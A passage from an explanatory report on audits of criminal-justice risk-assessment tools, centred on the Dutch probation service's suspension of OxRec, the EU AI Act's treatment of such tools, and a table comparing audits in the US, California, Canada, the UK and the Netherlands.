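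In the six years after van Dijck's warning, nobody measured whether OxRec treated people with a migrant background differently. The inspectors did not measure this either, but checked the inputs against a list. Such a check can show that an agency has not justified its choices, but not how large any gap in treatment is or which group it disadvantages. Measuring the gap should be possible, because Statistics Netherlands holds data on where people and their parents were born. Researchers used such data to measure bias in the student finance agency's fraud checks.

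The probation service suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the review came out. The justice minister responsible said in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that the service had already corrected the swapped formulas and would study possible discrimination before using the tool again. The ministry also said that nobody could now establish whether the errors had changed any advice or sentence. Officers' own judgements had matched the tool in 78% of cases, but nobody can know how many officers would have reached the same view without it.

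Three other tools stayed in use, all for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. One is a revised version of the Static-99, which Ewert had challenged. Researchers had tested the revised version on Dutch men, with data from 1995 to 2002. The inspectors found no sign that anyone had validated the other two in the Netherlands.

### The EU's AI Act

The inspectors also had to decide whether OxRec falls under the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It allows AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. The ban generally does not cover software that only forecasts where crimes will occur. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as searching for a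 kidnap victim.

The inspectors classed OxRec as "high-risk" because officers combined its score with their own assessment, although it had at first looked like a banned system. The high-risk category includes most AI for assessing who will offend or reoffend. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep records and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system. Police systems go into a non-public section of the EU's register, which makes outside audits harder.

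The Act's most useful provision for racial equity is an exception to data protection law. European law generally restricts the processing of data on race or ethnic origin. The Act lets the developer of a high-risk system use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The developer must limit access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected. The exception removes a legal obstacle, but someone still has to collect the data. It also does little to help a court or probation service check a tool it has bought. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to such users.

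The same proposal would delay the rules for high-risk systems. They were due to apply to new systems of this kind in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. Public bodies with older systems have longer to comply. The inspectors interpret the rules to mean that the probation service must meet most of the requirements for OxRec from 2 August 2030, twelve years after it began using the tool.

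The probation service disputed that the Act applied, arguing that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. The inspectors replied that the legal definition does not require this. But they concluded that the three tools for sexual offences are not AI, because people rather than a computer had devised their scoring rules. If they are right, an agency could escape the Act's bias checks by choosing a points-based checklist, even one that nobody has tested on the local population. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, has since examined the boundary between traditional statistics and AI.

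### Race data, independence and consequences

| Audit | Race or ethnicity data | Who did the testing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | Yes, for five groups | Outside researchers hired by the Justice Department | New cut-offs, but continued overprediction |
| California's pretrial tools | Yes | Pretrial agencies, alone or with the Judicial Council | Published reports, with no duty to change a tool |
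| Canada's prison assessments | The Court faulted the lack of research on Indigenous people | The prison service, after the judgment | A declaration and new research |
| UK Police National Database | Yes | A national laboratory, at the Home Office's request | A new algorithm and a promised watchdog |
| OxRec | No | A government inspectorate | Suspension |

The audit without any ethnicity data had the quickest effect, perhaps partly because swapped formulas are clearly a mistake under any definition of fairness. PATTERN's reviewers measured its racial differences thoroughly, but every remedy involves a legal risk, a new source of data or a choice between groups. The department can study those remedies for years while it publishes the differences.

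Publicity also seems to have mattered more than formal independence. British police leaders knew about the false matches for over a year, but the regulator learned of them only days before the public did. PATTERN's reviews are public by law, so outsiders can at least see that the gap for Black women has grown.

None of these auditors could order an agency to stop using a tool. The Dutch inspectors said only that suspending OxRec would be logical if the service could not fix it quickly, and they noted the service's warning that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work. The service suspended the tool anyway, and officers now check one another's assessments instead.
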